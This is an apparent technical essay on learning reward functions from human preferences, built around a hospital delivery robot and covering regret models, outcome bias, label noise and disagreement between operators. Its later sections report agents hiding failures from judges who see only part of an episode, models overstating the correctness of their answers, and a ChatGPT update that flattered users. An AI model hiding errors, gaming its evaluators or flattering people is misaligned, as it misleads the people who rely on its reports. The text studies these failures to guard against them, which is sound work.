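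Suppose the robot is three minutes from the nurses' station and loses one point per minute. Driving on for a minute has an advantage of 0, waiting has −1, and driving back has −2. A planner that adds up exact advantages still finds the best plan, which totals zero while every worse plan totals less. It doesn't need to look ahead, because each step's advantage already includes the consequences.

Learned advantages contain errors, though, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change how well they fit preferences between clips of equal length. If every value is 1.1 too high, waiting scores 0.1 a minute. A planner that sums these values will then keep the robot waiting outside the station forever, while one that picks the highest-scoring next step will still drive on, because driving scores 1.1.

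More generally, the outcome depends on loops, which are sequences of steps that end in the state where they began. If any loop has a positive total score, a planner that sums the scores never finishes. If all loops have negative totals, it always heads for an end state, even on a task that should continue, such as a patrol. Knox and colleagues compared summing with picking the best next step in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better.

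Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each finished run reduced the problem. This moved the best advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. A score for complete plans, like the one in pref-MCTS, avoids the problem because the planner never adds up step scores.

Advantages also depend on the building. If the lift closes for repairs, a step towards it that used to score 0 becomes a mistake, but a penalty of one point per minute remains correct. A planner that faces changing conditions therefore needs the underlying reward. Fitting that reward to regret-based answers is slower because V and Q change whenever the weights do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* speeds this up by calculating in advance how much of each feature a set of ready-made policies would collect from each state. The program can then estimate V for any weights by taking the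 best of those policies. With two or three weights and a small map, solving the planning problem again for each candidate set of weights is probably practical too.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the reply with the highest learned score, without adding up scores over the conversation. This would be odd if the score were a reward, but it is the right method if the score is an advantage.

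### Changing how people judge

An engineer can try to get people to judge in the way the program assumes, instead of finding a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a similar delivery game. In three versions of the test, they showed participants each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of these, or changed only the question they were asked. Each version had a control group of similar size.

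| Intervention | People in the group | Judgements moved towards the intended model | Reward learned with that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing partial return | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Showing regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Training in partial return | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training in regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training in partial return, then a new game | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training in regret, then a new game | 10 | No | Better |
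| Asking about "better immediate outcomes" | 9 | Slightly | Better |
| Asking about "better decision-making" | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Showing people the quantities is only a proof of concept, since calculating them requires the reward that the program is trying to learn. Training people is more practical, but regret training didn't carry over to a new game about a spaceship. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning new rules tired people out, and participants in that group reported more trouble focusing. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's judgements in the new game already fitted regret better than the judgements of those trained in partial return fitted partial return.

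The rewards learned after regret training were still better than the control group's in the new game. This is weak evidence either way, because each group had ten people and the researchers compared the performance curves by eye.

A further experiment, again with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Asking about decision-making did not shift answers significantly. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret. A hospital should therefore test its wording before relying on it.

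The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, since a person can prefer winning a lottery to losing it and still think that buying the ticket was a mistake. This could be valuable in cases like the risky route. Asking the nurse which result she would rather have had reveals only how she ranks 6, 10 and 40 minutes. If she also says that the safe route was the better decision given the odds, the drop in value from 10 to 40 minutes must be more than four times the drop from 6 to 10. That one answer gives information about the strength of her preferences that a hundred comparisons of results may not.

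### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore the result of a decision even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 40 people to rate choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take 200 dollars or an 80% chance of 300 dollars. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that he had no further information. They rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

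The result of the option he turned down also affected the scores. Taking the safe 200 dollars scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A nurse who watches the safe and risky runs side by side sees both results, so luck on the risky route could also affect how she judges the safe one.

In an earlier experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions. The researchers asked eight of them whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still rated decisions significantly higher when the treatment succeeded. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings on average to decisions that turned out well.

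In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of this experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. On a scale from −3 to 3, a physician's decision to operate scored 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. The bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count. But most participants thought they should consider the outcome, so an operator giving feedback on an agent's decisions may need an explicit instruction not to.

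Results can be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may suggest that the decision-maker knew of a danger, and that results help people estimate the odds of similar events. A 40-minute delivery should raise the planner's forecast of how often the lift jams. If the delay also lowers the preference score for using lifts, the planner counts it twice.

The simplest way to keep the results from influencing the nurse's judgment is to have her judge the two plans, with the forecast odds, before she sees how the runs ended. If she has already seen the results, the screen can at least show the information the robot had when it set out.

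### Feedback after the consequences are known

The problem with judging early is that the operator has to predict what will happen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. If customers rate the chatbot before their purchase arrives, training rewards it for raising their expectations, whether or not the product is good.

The proposed remedy is hindsight simulation. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the required resolution. The customer judges the conversation only after this simulation. Errors in the simulation do less harm than one might expect, because nothing the chatbot says can influence the simulated result. During training, another language model played the customers.

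The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the maximum at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
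|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings don't distinguish between the two chatbots, although one of them gave much worse advice.

Delayed feedback makes sense when the result uncovers facts that the operator would otherwise have to guess. The chatbot had the product data, and the television either has the resolution or it doesn't, so the result reveals whether the chatbot's advice was true. Judging before the result makes more sense where luck matters. A jammed lift reveals little about the robot's decision if everyone already knew the odds, and showing a single simulated result would recreate the 80% problem of the risky route. Showing several results for each plan, in realistic proportions,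 would address both the guesswork and the effect of luck.

### Judging unfinished runs by their expected future

Operators also have to predict when they judge a clip that stops halfway. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model such judgements with the bootstrapped return, which adds the reward that the person expects after the clip to the reward within it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes the model as

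P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) + E(A) − R(B) − E(B)),

where E is the expected future reward from the clip's last state. Regret uses the best possible future, whereas this model can use the judge's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If a clip ends as the robot enters the lift, a nurse who thinks the lift is broken will reject it for a reason that has nothing to do with her goals. Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can still infer people's goals if they choose in this way, whatever they believe about the future.

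In June 2026, Kim, Cho and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by what the model could have done instead. Their method, RePO, starts from the DPO score, which rises as training makes a step more likely, and subtracts a penalty that depends on how far the model that produced the run would later depart from the best behaviour. A promising step therefore scores lower if the same model would probably follow it with poor ones.

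On school mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 80.5% after training with RePO and 77.3% after DPO. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 90.6% with RePO and 87.9% with DPO, but 90.8% with KTO, an existing method based on a different theory of human judgement. The researchers also added correct solutions with their endings cut off to the training data as worse examples. This improved DPO's results but hardly changed RePO's, which suggests that RePO already favours finished reasoning.

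Automatic judges and answer checks supplied the labels in these tests, so the tests show that the formula can train models well, but not that people judge unfinished runs this way. For a delivery robot, it is easier to let the nurse watch the whole run, so that her answer doesn't depend on her guess about the lift.

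## Inconsistent answers and disagreement between operators

Even a nurse who watches whole deliveries will sometimes contradict her own earlier answers or a colleague's. These contradictions, which engineers tend to lump together as noise, have at least four causes that need different treatment. Repeating the same question on another day, with the positions of the two runs swapped, helps distinguish the causes.

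| Cause | Example | What happens when the question comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The nurse presses the wrong key | She usually gives the other answer |
| Change of mind | The ward gets busier and she starts to mind crossings | She keeps to her new answer |
| Circular preference | She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | The same circle comes back |
| Difference between people | The day nurse prefers the corridor, the night nurse the ward | Each nurse repeats her own answer |

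### What random flips do to the score

Suppose the nurse prefers the corridor run to the ward run 90% of the time, and a faulty button reverses 20% of her answers at random. The corridor then wins in the log with a frequency of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The faulty button doesn't change which run is preferred, but it reduces the Bradley–Terry gap between the two runs from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The majority of three answers favors the wrong run 2.8% of the time without the faulty button, and the program needs 13 answers to do about as well with it.

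Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. If they instead halved every gap, a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan would make the same choices as before.

| True preference | True gap | Preference in the log with 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

No run can win more than 80% of the logged comparisons, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39. Suppose the first row is about one minute of delay and the last is about clipping a patient's bed. To the nurse, a clipped bed is as bad as 11 minutes of delay. In the learned score it is as bad as 5.6 minutes, so the planner would clip a bed to save eight minutes. Flips stop being harmless when the planner has to weigh one serious problem against many small ones. (At 50% flips there is nothing left to learn, because every preference appears as 50%.)

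### How many errors a planner tolerates

Dann and colleagues tested pref-MCTS, their tree-search planner, with a simulated user who cared about how quickly the agent achieved each goal. For each answer, a program added random noise to the true scores of two trajectories and picked the one with the higher result. The four noise levels reversed 6.4%, 10.9%, 15.6% and 25.1% of the answers. The planner's schedules hardly got worse until about 10–15% of the answers were wrong. At 25% they were clearly worse, but still better than those of the goal-counting scheduler, which uses no feedback.

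This error is mild because it mostly reverses answers about nearly equal trajectories, where a wrong answer does little harm, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for inconsistent answers on close pairs. It also shrinks all the gaps between scores by roughly the same factor, which pref-MCTS undoes when it rescales the scores.

Errors that can occur on any pair of runs seem to do more damage than errors limited to similar runs. The model gives a low probability to an answer that prefers a collision to a clean run, so that answer moves the weights much further than a wrong answer about two similar runs. *Residual Reward Models* tested both kinds of error on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The table shows how often the arm succeeded after training.

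| How the simulated teacher erred | Score learned from answers alone | Answers plus an engineer's rough formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on close pairs | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| 10% of answers flipped anywhere | 16.0% | 98.8% |
| 15% of answers flipped anywhere | 2.3% | 46.0% |

The results in the first row come from a different learning method and a shorter training run than those in the other two, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In the last column, the reward is an engineer's distance-based formula plus a learned correction of at most one point in either direction. That correction can be as large as the formula's own value. Planners usually already have such a formula in their cost function, so learning a correction to it instead of a whole new score looks like an easy way to protect against bad labels.

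Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found a gentler decline. They flipped up to 20% of the simulated answers about a four-legged robot, and their method still outperformed the alternatives. Probably no error rate is safe for every planner. An engineer can look for a particular planner's limit by deliberately flipping some of the logged answers and counting how many routes change.

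### When people contradict the reference reward

Unlike simulated users, people have no true score defined in advance. Yang and colleagues also compared two sets of human judgements about a simulated robot hand handling a pen with the task's reference reward. The judgements contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one set and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy.

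Random error is a poor explanation for contradiction rates above 50%, because someone who guesses every time still agrees with the reference reward about half the time. A small set of labels could exceed 50% by chance. With 100 labels, pure guessing would produce at least 55 contradictions 18% of the time and at least 60 contradictions 3% of the time. If chance isn't the reason, the labellers were judging by something that the reference reward leaves out or scores in the opposite direction.

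There is some direct evidence that people contradict the scores deliberately. In *Residual Reward Models*, some volunteers rejected the higher-scoring clip because it looked clumsy. Both totals were on the screen, so the volunteers are unlikely to have overlooked them. The paper illustrates this kind of comparison but does not report how often it occurred, so the share of contradictions that are deliberate is unknown.

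The policies that Yang and colleagues trained on the pen labels don't show whether those labels mostly contradict the reference reward either. They scored 70 and 89 under that reward, about as well as or better than the strongest alternative, which seems too high if the labels mostly contradict it. But a policy trained on fixed recordings tends to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so it can score well despite its labels.

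When a nurse's answer contradicts the current cost function, the hospital should ask her why she gave it. Treating the answer as an error assumes that the cost function is right, which the feedback was meant to test.

### The same behaviour, different scores

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked at how consistently each person scores an agent's behaviour. They used recordings of 50 people who had each watched agents learn three video games and scored the agents' behaviour continuously between −1 and 1, for five or ten minutes per game. Most of these people did not give similar scores to similar clips. Ji and Chen also picked out nearly identical clips from different moments in one person's session, and that person had scored them very differently. The inconsistency was weakest in bowling, the simplest game.

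People may have answered inconsistently because their standards shifted. Early on, people reward an agent for trying things, and later they expect it to reach the goal. The inconsistency would then reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake. The clips may also leave out what the person knew. Each clip holds three consecutive images, so searching a corner of the map for the first time looks the same as searching it for the third.

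If standards drift slowly, scores given close together should still be comparable. Ji and Chen therefore turned the ratings into comparisons:

1. Take ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds.
2. Compare every clip with every other one, which gives 45 pairs.
3. Prefer the clip with the higher score, but call the pair equal if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range.
4. Fit a Bradley–Terry score to these pairs.

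Agents then continued training on the learned score without human feedback. With ratings from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this method worked better in all three games than a model that predicted the ratings directly. Dropping either the five-second window or the rule for ties made the results worse. With ratings from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than direct prediction in one game, a treasure hunt, so the conversion doesn't make up for poor ratings.

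A delivery robot makes perhaps a few runs an hour, so five-second windows are too short for comparing whole episodes. The equivalent would be to compare ratings only within one shift. If an operator's standards change over weeks, the program can also give recent answers more weight, but this leaves it with fewer answers to learn from.

### Circular preferences

Some contradictions come from a rule that the operator applies consistently. Suppose a nurse compares two runs by time if they differ by three minutes or more, and otherwise by ward crossings.

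| Run | Minutes | Ward crossings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 1 |

An operator prefers run B to run A and run C to run B, because each has fewer crossings and takes only two minutes longer, which doesn't matter to her. But she prefers A to C, because four minutes does matter. No score can fit these answers, since C would have to score higher than B, B higher than A, and A higher than C. With one answer per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three runs the same score and predicts 50% for each comparison. The planner then treats her as indifferent, although she has a firm preference in every pair.

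Mistakes can also produce circular preferences, in which an operator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If an operator has a clear ranking but answers each comparison wrongly with probability ε, independently of the others, the expected share of circular triples is ε(1 − ε). This is 9% when one answer in ten is wrong, and it can't exceed 25%, the rate for pure guessing. If the same circle appears when the operator compares the same pairs again, it probably reflects their real preferences.

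The planner has to choose one of the three routes, so the simplest solution is to show the operator all three at once and ask which she would take. If she can state her rule, an engineer can also add it directly, for instance by making the planner ignore small differences in time.

### Repeated questions and noise-aware losses

Repeating questions is the most direct way to measure slips. If the nurse has a firm preference and each answer is wrong with probability ε, her two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 18% therefore corresponds to an error rate of 10%. This estimate is too high if she is close to indifferent, and too low if she remembers her first answer.

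Repetition can also correct slips. If 20% of answers are wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of five 5.8%. However, operators must watch three or five times as much, and three answers about different pairs usually give the program more information about the weights. Repeating only the questions whose answers are unlikely under the current score takes less watching, but it biases the data towards that score, because wrong answers that agree with it are never rechecked. Repeating a random sample as well helps.

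Once an engineer has an estimate of ε, the program can build it into the loss. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the nurse prefers a run, the probability that the log shows that preference is

(1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P).

Fitting a model in which each answer is flipped with probability ε corrects for the shrinkage of logged preferences toward 50%. With ε at 0.2, a logged preference of 74% corresponds to a true preference of 90%. The model also limits how much a single answer can add to the loss. An answer to which the plain model gave a probability of 0.02 now adds 1.55 instead of 3.9. Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed in 2017 that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random, which corresponds to an ε of 0.05.

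The correction distorts the estimated preference if ε is wrong. If the nurse makes no errors and really prefers the corridor 74% of the time, assuming a 20% error rate turns a moderate preference into a strong one. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. If tired nurses mostly misjudge long runs, using one ε for all pairs will correct the short runs too much and the long ones too little.

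### Filtering out bad answers

A program can instead delete answers that look wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this when training models to score chatbot responses. They kept a pair of responses if its label agreed with both a model trained on human-checked labels and a second automatic judge. In a test on 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and putting them back helped further, and in the final version raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

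These benchmarks include many questions about mathematics, code and facts, where one answer is right. Operators can prefer different things without either being wrong, so the same procedure can erase a minority's preference. Suppose eight of ten nurses prefer the route through the corridor and two prefer the route through the ward. A filter that removes disagreement with the majority would delete the two nurses' answers and make an 80% preference look unanimous. Reversing those answers instead would be worse, since it would count both nurses as supporters of the route they reject.

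Before deleting suspicious answers, an engineer can group them by person. If half of a nurse's suspicious answers predict the other half, which slips wouldn't do, she has a preference that the score doesn't capture, and the answers should stay.

Giving annotators better information may help more than any filter. Liu and colleagues compared three ways for human annotators to check the same kind of data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their checks improved the resulting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what to look for in each case, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. Much of what looked like noise apparently came from a lack of information. A hospital could show the nurse how crowded the ward was and how urgent the delivery was before she compares two runs.

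### How one score can suit nobody

Suppose two nurses share a robot. Ana works in surgery and needs medicine within ten minutes. Ben's patients wake up whenever the robot crosses the ward. The last two columns show how much each route is worth to Ana and Ben.

| Route | Minutes | Ward crossings | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Half ward, half corridor | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
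| Lobby | 14 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two nurses, Ana and Ben, each compare every pair of routes, and the program fits one score per route to all their answers. Ana always prefers the faster route and Ben the one with fewer crossings. They both prefer the half-and-half route to the lobby route but disagree about every other pair. The fitted scores are 0.53 for the half-and-half route, 0 for the ward and corridor routes, and −0.53 for the lobby route. The planner therefore sends every delivery along the half-and-half route, which is too slow for Ana and too disruptive for Ben.

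Averaging the routes' values would not have produced this result, because the ward and the corridor average 5 and the half-and-half route averages 2. The pooled fit goes wrong because comparisons don't record how strongly each nurse prefers one route to another. When the data contain every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by the share of comparisons they win, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Under this rule, options nobody wants can decide the winner. If the engineer had left out the lobby, the other three routes would have tied.

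The log also hides the conflict, because the ward wins half its comparisons with the corridor, as it would if neither nurse had a preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for influences on the answers that the data leave out, such as the nurse's name in this example. Its method learns a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. Here the distribution should be wide for the ward and the corridor and narrow for the other two routes, which would let the engineer see that an average conceals a disagreement. If the log records who gave each answer, as it should, the program can separate the answers by nurse.

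### Averaging, separate scores and groups

Averaging works when people want the same thing and differ mainly in how well they judge it. In a second version of their method, Ji and Chen fitted a separate score for each of the 50 people and labelled every pair of clips with the share of scores that favoured each one, so a pair could count as 70% in favour of one clip. This gave the best results of their methods whether they used the 15 best test-takers or everyone, and in two of the three games the agents outperformed agents trained on expert-designed rewards. Replacing the share with a majority vote gave worse results, and fitting one score to everyone's pooled data did about as well as the share only in the bowling game. But everyone who watched the treasure hunt presumably wanted the agent to find the treasure, whereas Ana and Ben have no such common goal.

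A separate score for each person would suit both Ana and Ben, provided each of them gives enough answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a compromise that sorts users into a few groups. The program fits a score for each group, moves every user to the group whose score best explains their answers, and repeats. Each user's answers also count towards the other groups' scores, at 5% of their normal weight, so that a very small group's score doesn't depend on only a handful of answers.

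Kim and colleagues tested their method with 30 simulated users and four simulated walking robots. The users differed in how they weighed three qualities, such as posture, direction and speed, and each marked 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Three measures showed how well the resulting behaviour suited the users: the average over all users, the average over the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which drops sharply if anyone does very badly. Using three or five groups generally did better on all three measures than using one pooled score or separate scores. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

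The best choice depended on how much feedback each user gave. In a further test on one of the robots:

- **10 to 50 labels per user:** groups were well ahead of both alternatives overall, although the pooled score did as well or better for the worst-off users.
- **500 labels per user:** separate scores gave the highest average and the highest geometric mean. The pooled score had become much worse for the worst-off users.

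The researchers simulated the users with formulas that differed only in how they weighted three chosen qualities. Real nurses may not fall into clear groups, and marking single clips as good or bad gives different information from comparing deliveries, so the label counts are only a rough guide. Still, a nurse who gives 20 answers is closer to the first case than to the second. A hospital also knows some likely groups in advance, such as wards and shifts. It could fit one score per ward and use it as the starting estimate of each nurse's preferences, which her own answers would gradually replace.

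Separate scores only help if the robot can act on them. It can take the ward when a delivery is for Ana alone and the corridor when it is for Ben alone. If one run carries medicine for both, no route fully satisfies both nurses, and the best choice depends on which of the three measures is used. The plain average is higher for the ward or the corridor, which gives one nurse everything and the other nothing. The geometric mean and the outcome for the worse-off nurse are both higher for the half-and-half route. More feedback won't resolve this, so the hospital has to decide which measure the planner should use.

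## Systematic bias and agents that learn to please the judge

Majority votes, repeated questions and noise-aware losses correct random errors in operators' answers, but only if operators are right more often than wrong about each pair. When a systematic bias leads most operators to make the same mistake, collecting more answers increases the planner's confidence in the wrong answer.

### Why more answers do not cure a shared bias

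Suppose a patient steps out of a doorway in front of the hospital robot. In one run the robot brakes hard and jolts to a stop a metre away. In another it slows gently and glides past with 20 centimetres to spare. The hard stop is safer, but operators who watch the recordings prefer the glide 70% of the time because it looks more competent. The table compares these operators with operators who want the hard stop but press the wrong key 30% of the time.

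| Answers collected | Chance that the majority favours the glide, with 30% slips | Chance with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 101 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

The Bradley–Terry fit puts the glide ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The 95% interval for this gap runs from about 0.4 to 1.3 after 100 answers, and from 0.80 to 0.89 after 10,000. These intervals measure only random error, so a narrow one can look like stronger evidence than it is. Asking the same question again doesn't help, because the biased operators give the same answer. Filtering out minority answers would remove the correct ones.

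To call this a bias, the hospital needs some standard besides the operators' answers. If both runs had kept a metre away from the patient, choosing the smoother one would just be a preference. Here the standard is the distance to the patient, which the robot's sensors record, and which most operators would probably care about if they saw it. Displaying that distance beside each recording is therefore the first thing to try. (Outcome bias, in which people mark down sound decisions that turned out badly, is another error of this kind.)

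### Features that merely accompany what people like

A score can also be wrong even when every answer is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two famous cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

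In the hospital, hard stops happen mostly in crowds. Suppose nurses dislike crowded runs and have no opinion about braking. Suppose also that in 95 of 100 comparisons the less crowded run had fewer hard stops, and in the other five it had more. If the log records braking but not crowding, a score that penalises hard stops predicts 95 answers correctly. It would do about as well on held-out answers from the same log, because they contain the same correlation. But a planner that uses this score will also avoid braking in the empty corridor, where a hard stop is the right response to an opening door.

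The five exceptions, which the score gets wrong, are the most useful pairs in the log. An engineer who looks for what they have in common may discover that the score leaves out crowding. The program can then show more pairs in which crowding and braking vary independently.

### Judges who see only part of the episode

Now suppose the ward has cameras and the service corridor has none. When the robot scrapes a door in the ward, the operator sees it and marks the run down. Scrapes in the corridor go unseen and don't affect the rating, so the planner learns to prefer the corridor partly because nobody can see what goes wrong there. It behaves as if it were hiding its mistakes, although it has no concept of hiding.

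Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case. Their judge sees part of an episode, forms a belief about the rest, and compares episodes by how good she expects them to have been. Let J(π) be the true average worth of an agent's behaviour π, and let J_obs(π) be its average worth as the judge estimates it. Then

J_obs(π) − J(π) = average overestimation − average underestimation.

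Training on the judge's answers maximises J_obs. Suppose the agent learns behaviour that looks better to her than the truly best behaviour but is worth less. Her overestimation minus her underestimation must then be larger for the learned behaviour, so either her overestimation has risen or her underestimation has fallen. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the judge. It does not concern intentions, and it also applies to direct preference optimisation.

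Their two examples involve an agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. The following numbers are made up.

**Hiding a failure.** The agent can suppress error messages. A failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if it doesn't, because a hidden error is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she considers both equally likely, she rates the empty log at −3, higher than the −5 she gives a visible error. Hiding the error gets the agent a higher rating unless she thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

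**Showing needless effort.** A successful installation is worth 6 to the user and normally produces no message. The agent can also print a long log, which she would rather not read and which lowers the value to 5. If she sees nothing, she rates the run at 6 times the probability she assigns to success. When she puts that probability below 83%, the long log earns a better rating.

The agent therefore learns to hide failures when the judge is too trusting, and to waste effort on proof when the judge is too suspicious. In small simulations by Lang and colleagues, the agent switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the first example, and did so with four exceptions in the second.

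They also tried building the judge's beliefs into the learning rule, which gave the best behaviour in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed. But the designer must know what the judge would believe after each possible view, and even then some questions remain open. For example, the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the designer cannot learn from any number of answers which of the two the user would prefer. A more practical suggestion is to combine easily obtained judgements of partial views with some harder-to-obtain judgements of complete ones. For the corridor, a bumper sensor that counts scrapes would probably be enough.

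Later experiments found similar behaviour in language models. Lang and colleagues cite two from 2024, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that models learn to deceive judges who see too little or have too little time. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts such as overstating the correctness of their answers. In some cases the normal performance score stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common, and some shortcuts became harder to remove once learned. The paper also covers automatic metrics, so it bears less directly on human preferences than the theorem.

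### What a hard search selects

Every learned score contains errors, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one that the score overrates. Suppose the true worth of plans follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, and the score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scored of 100 plans then has an average score of 3.5, half of which is error. With 1,000 plans, the best-scored plan averages 4.6 and is worth 2.3, so a longer search still finds better plans even though the score overrates them.

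The result changes if the score badly overrates a few plans. Suppose that in one plan out of 1,000, the robot passes between patients so closely and smoothly that it never brakes. This plan scores 10 points, but its true worth is −20.

| Plans compared | Average worth of the chosen plan if no plan is badly overrated | Chance that the search finds an overrated plan | Average worth of the chosen plan overall |
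|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −11.8 |

More computing power makes this planner worse, a problem known as over-optimisation. The operators have probably never seen such a plan, so none of their answers contradicts its score. A test with a short search would also miss the problem. (PlanCritic's genetic algorithm, which selected near misses that its critic wrongly accepted, made this kind of error on a small scale.)

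An engineer can test for this problem by having operators compare plans from a short search with plans from a long one, without saying which is which. If the operators prefer the plans from the short search, the planner is exploiting errors in the score. To limit this, the planner can subtract a penalty from the scores of plans on which plausible sets of weights disagree, or stay close to plans that operators have already judged. The penalty can't catch an error that all the plausible weights share, such as the preference for gliding past people.

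### Showing only the plans the score already favours

Feedback loops create a subtler problem, because the current score determines which episodes take place. Suppose nurses would prefer the corridor to the ward in 80% of comparisons. There is still about a 10% chance that the corridor loses at least two of the first three. If the planner then stops using the corridor, all later comparisons are between two ward runs. After 500 more answers, the score may be very accurate for ward runs, but its estimate for the corridor still rests on three answers. Held-out judgements won't reveal the mistake if they also come from ward runs.

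Drawing pairs at random doesn't help either, since the log contains no new corridor runs. The planner has to include some low-scoring plans. If one question in ten compared the corridor with the ward, 200 questions would yield 20 such comparisons, and the majority would switch to the corridor in over 99% of the cases that had started badly. An operator can judge a simulated run or an old recording, so the robot needn't drive a bad route to get these answers. Plans that break a safety rule should stay out of the sample unless they are simulated.

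The loop can also change the operators' judgment. A nurse who has watched only ward runs for a year may come to regard four crossings as normal, and then her answers really support the planner's choice.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The best-documented failure involving user ratings comes from a chatbot. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

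The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

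The checks before release failed for related reasons. OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the weakness of the training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively.

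This is direct evidence that human approval can change a deployed system for the worse. It doesn't show how much of the change the ratings caused, since OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for the update without the ratings. A thumbs-up also differs from a comparison of two finished episodes. But operators comparing episodes could just as easily prefer a delivery agent that always cheerfully reports success, and having the same operators evaluate the agent would not reveal the problem.

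### Models that side with their grader

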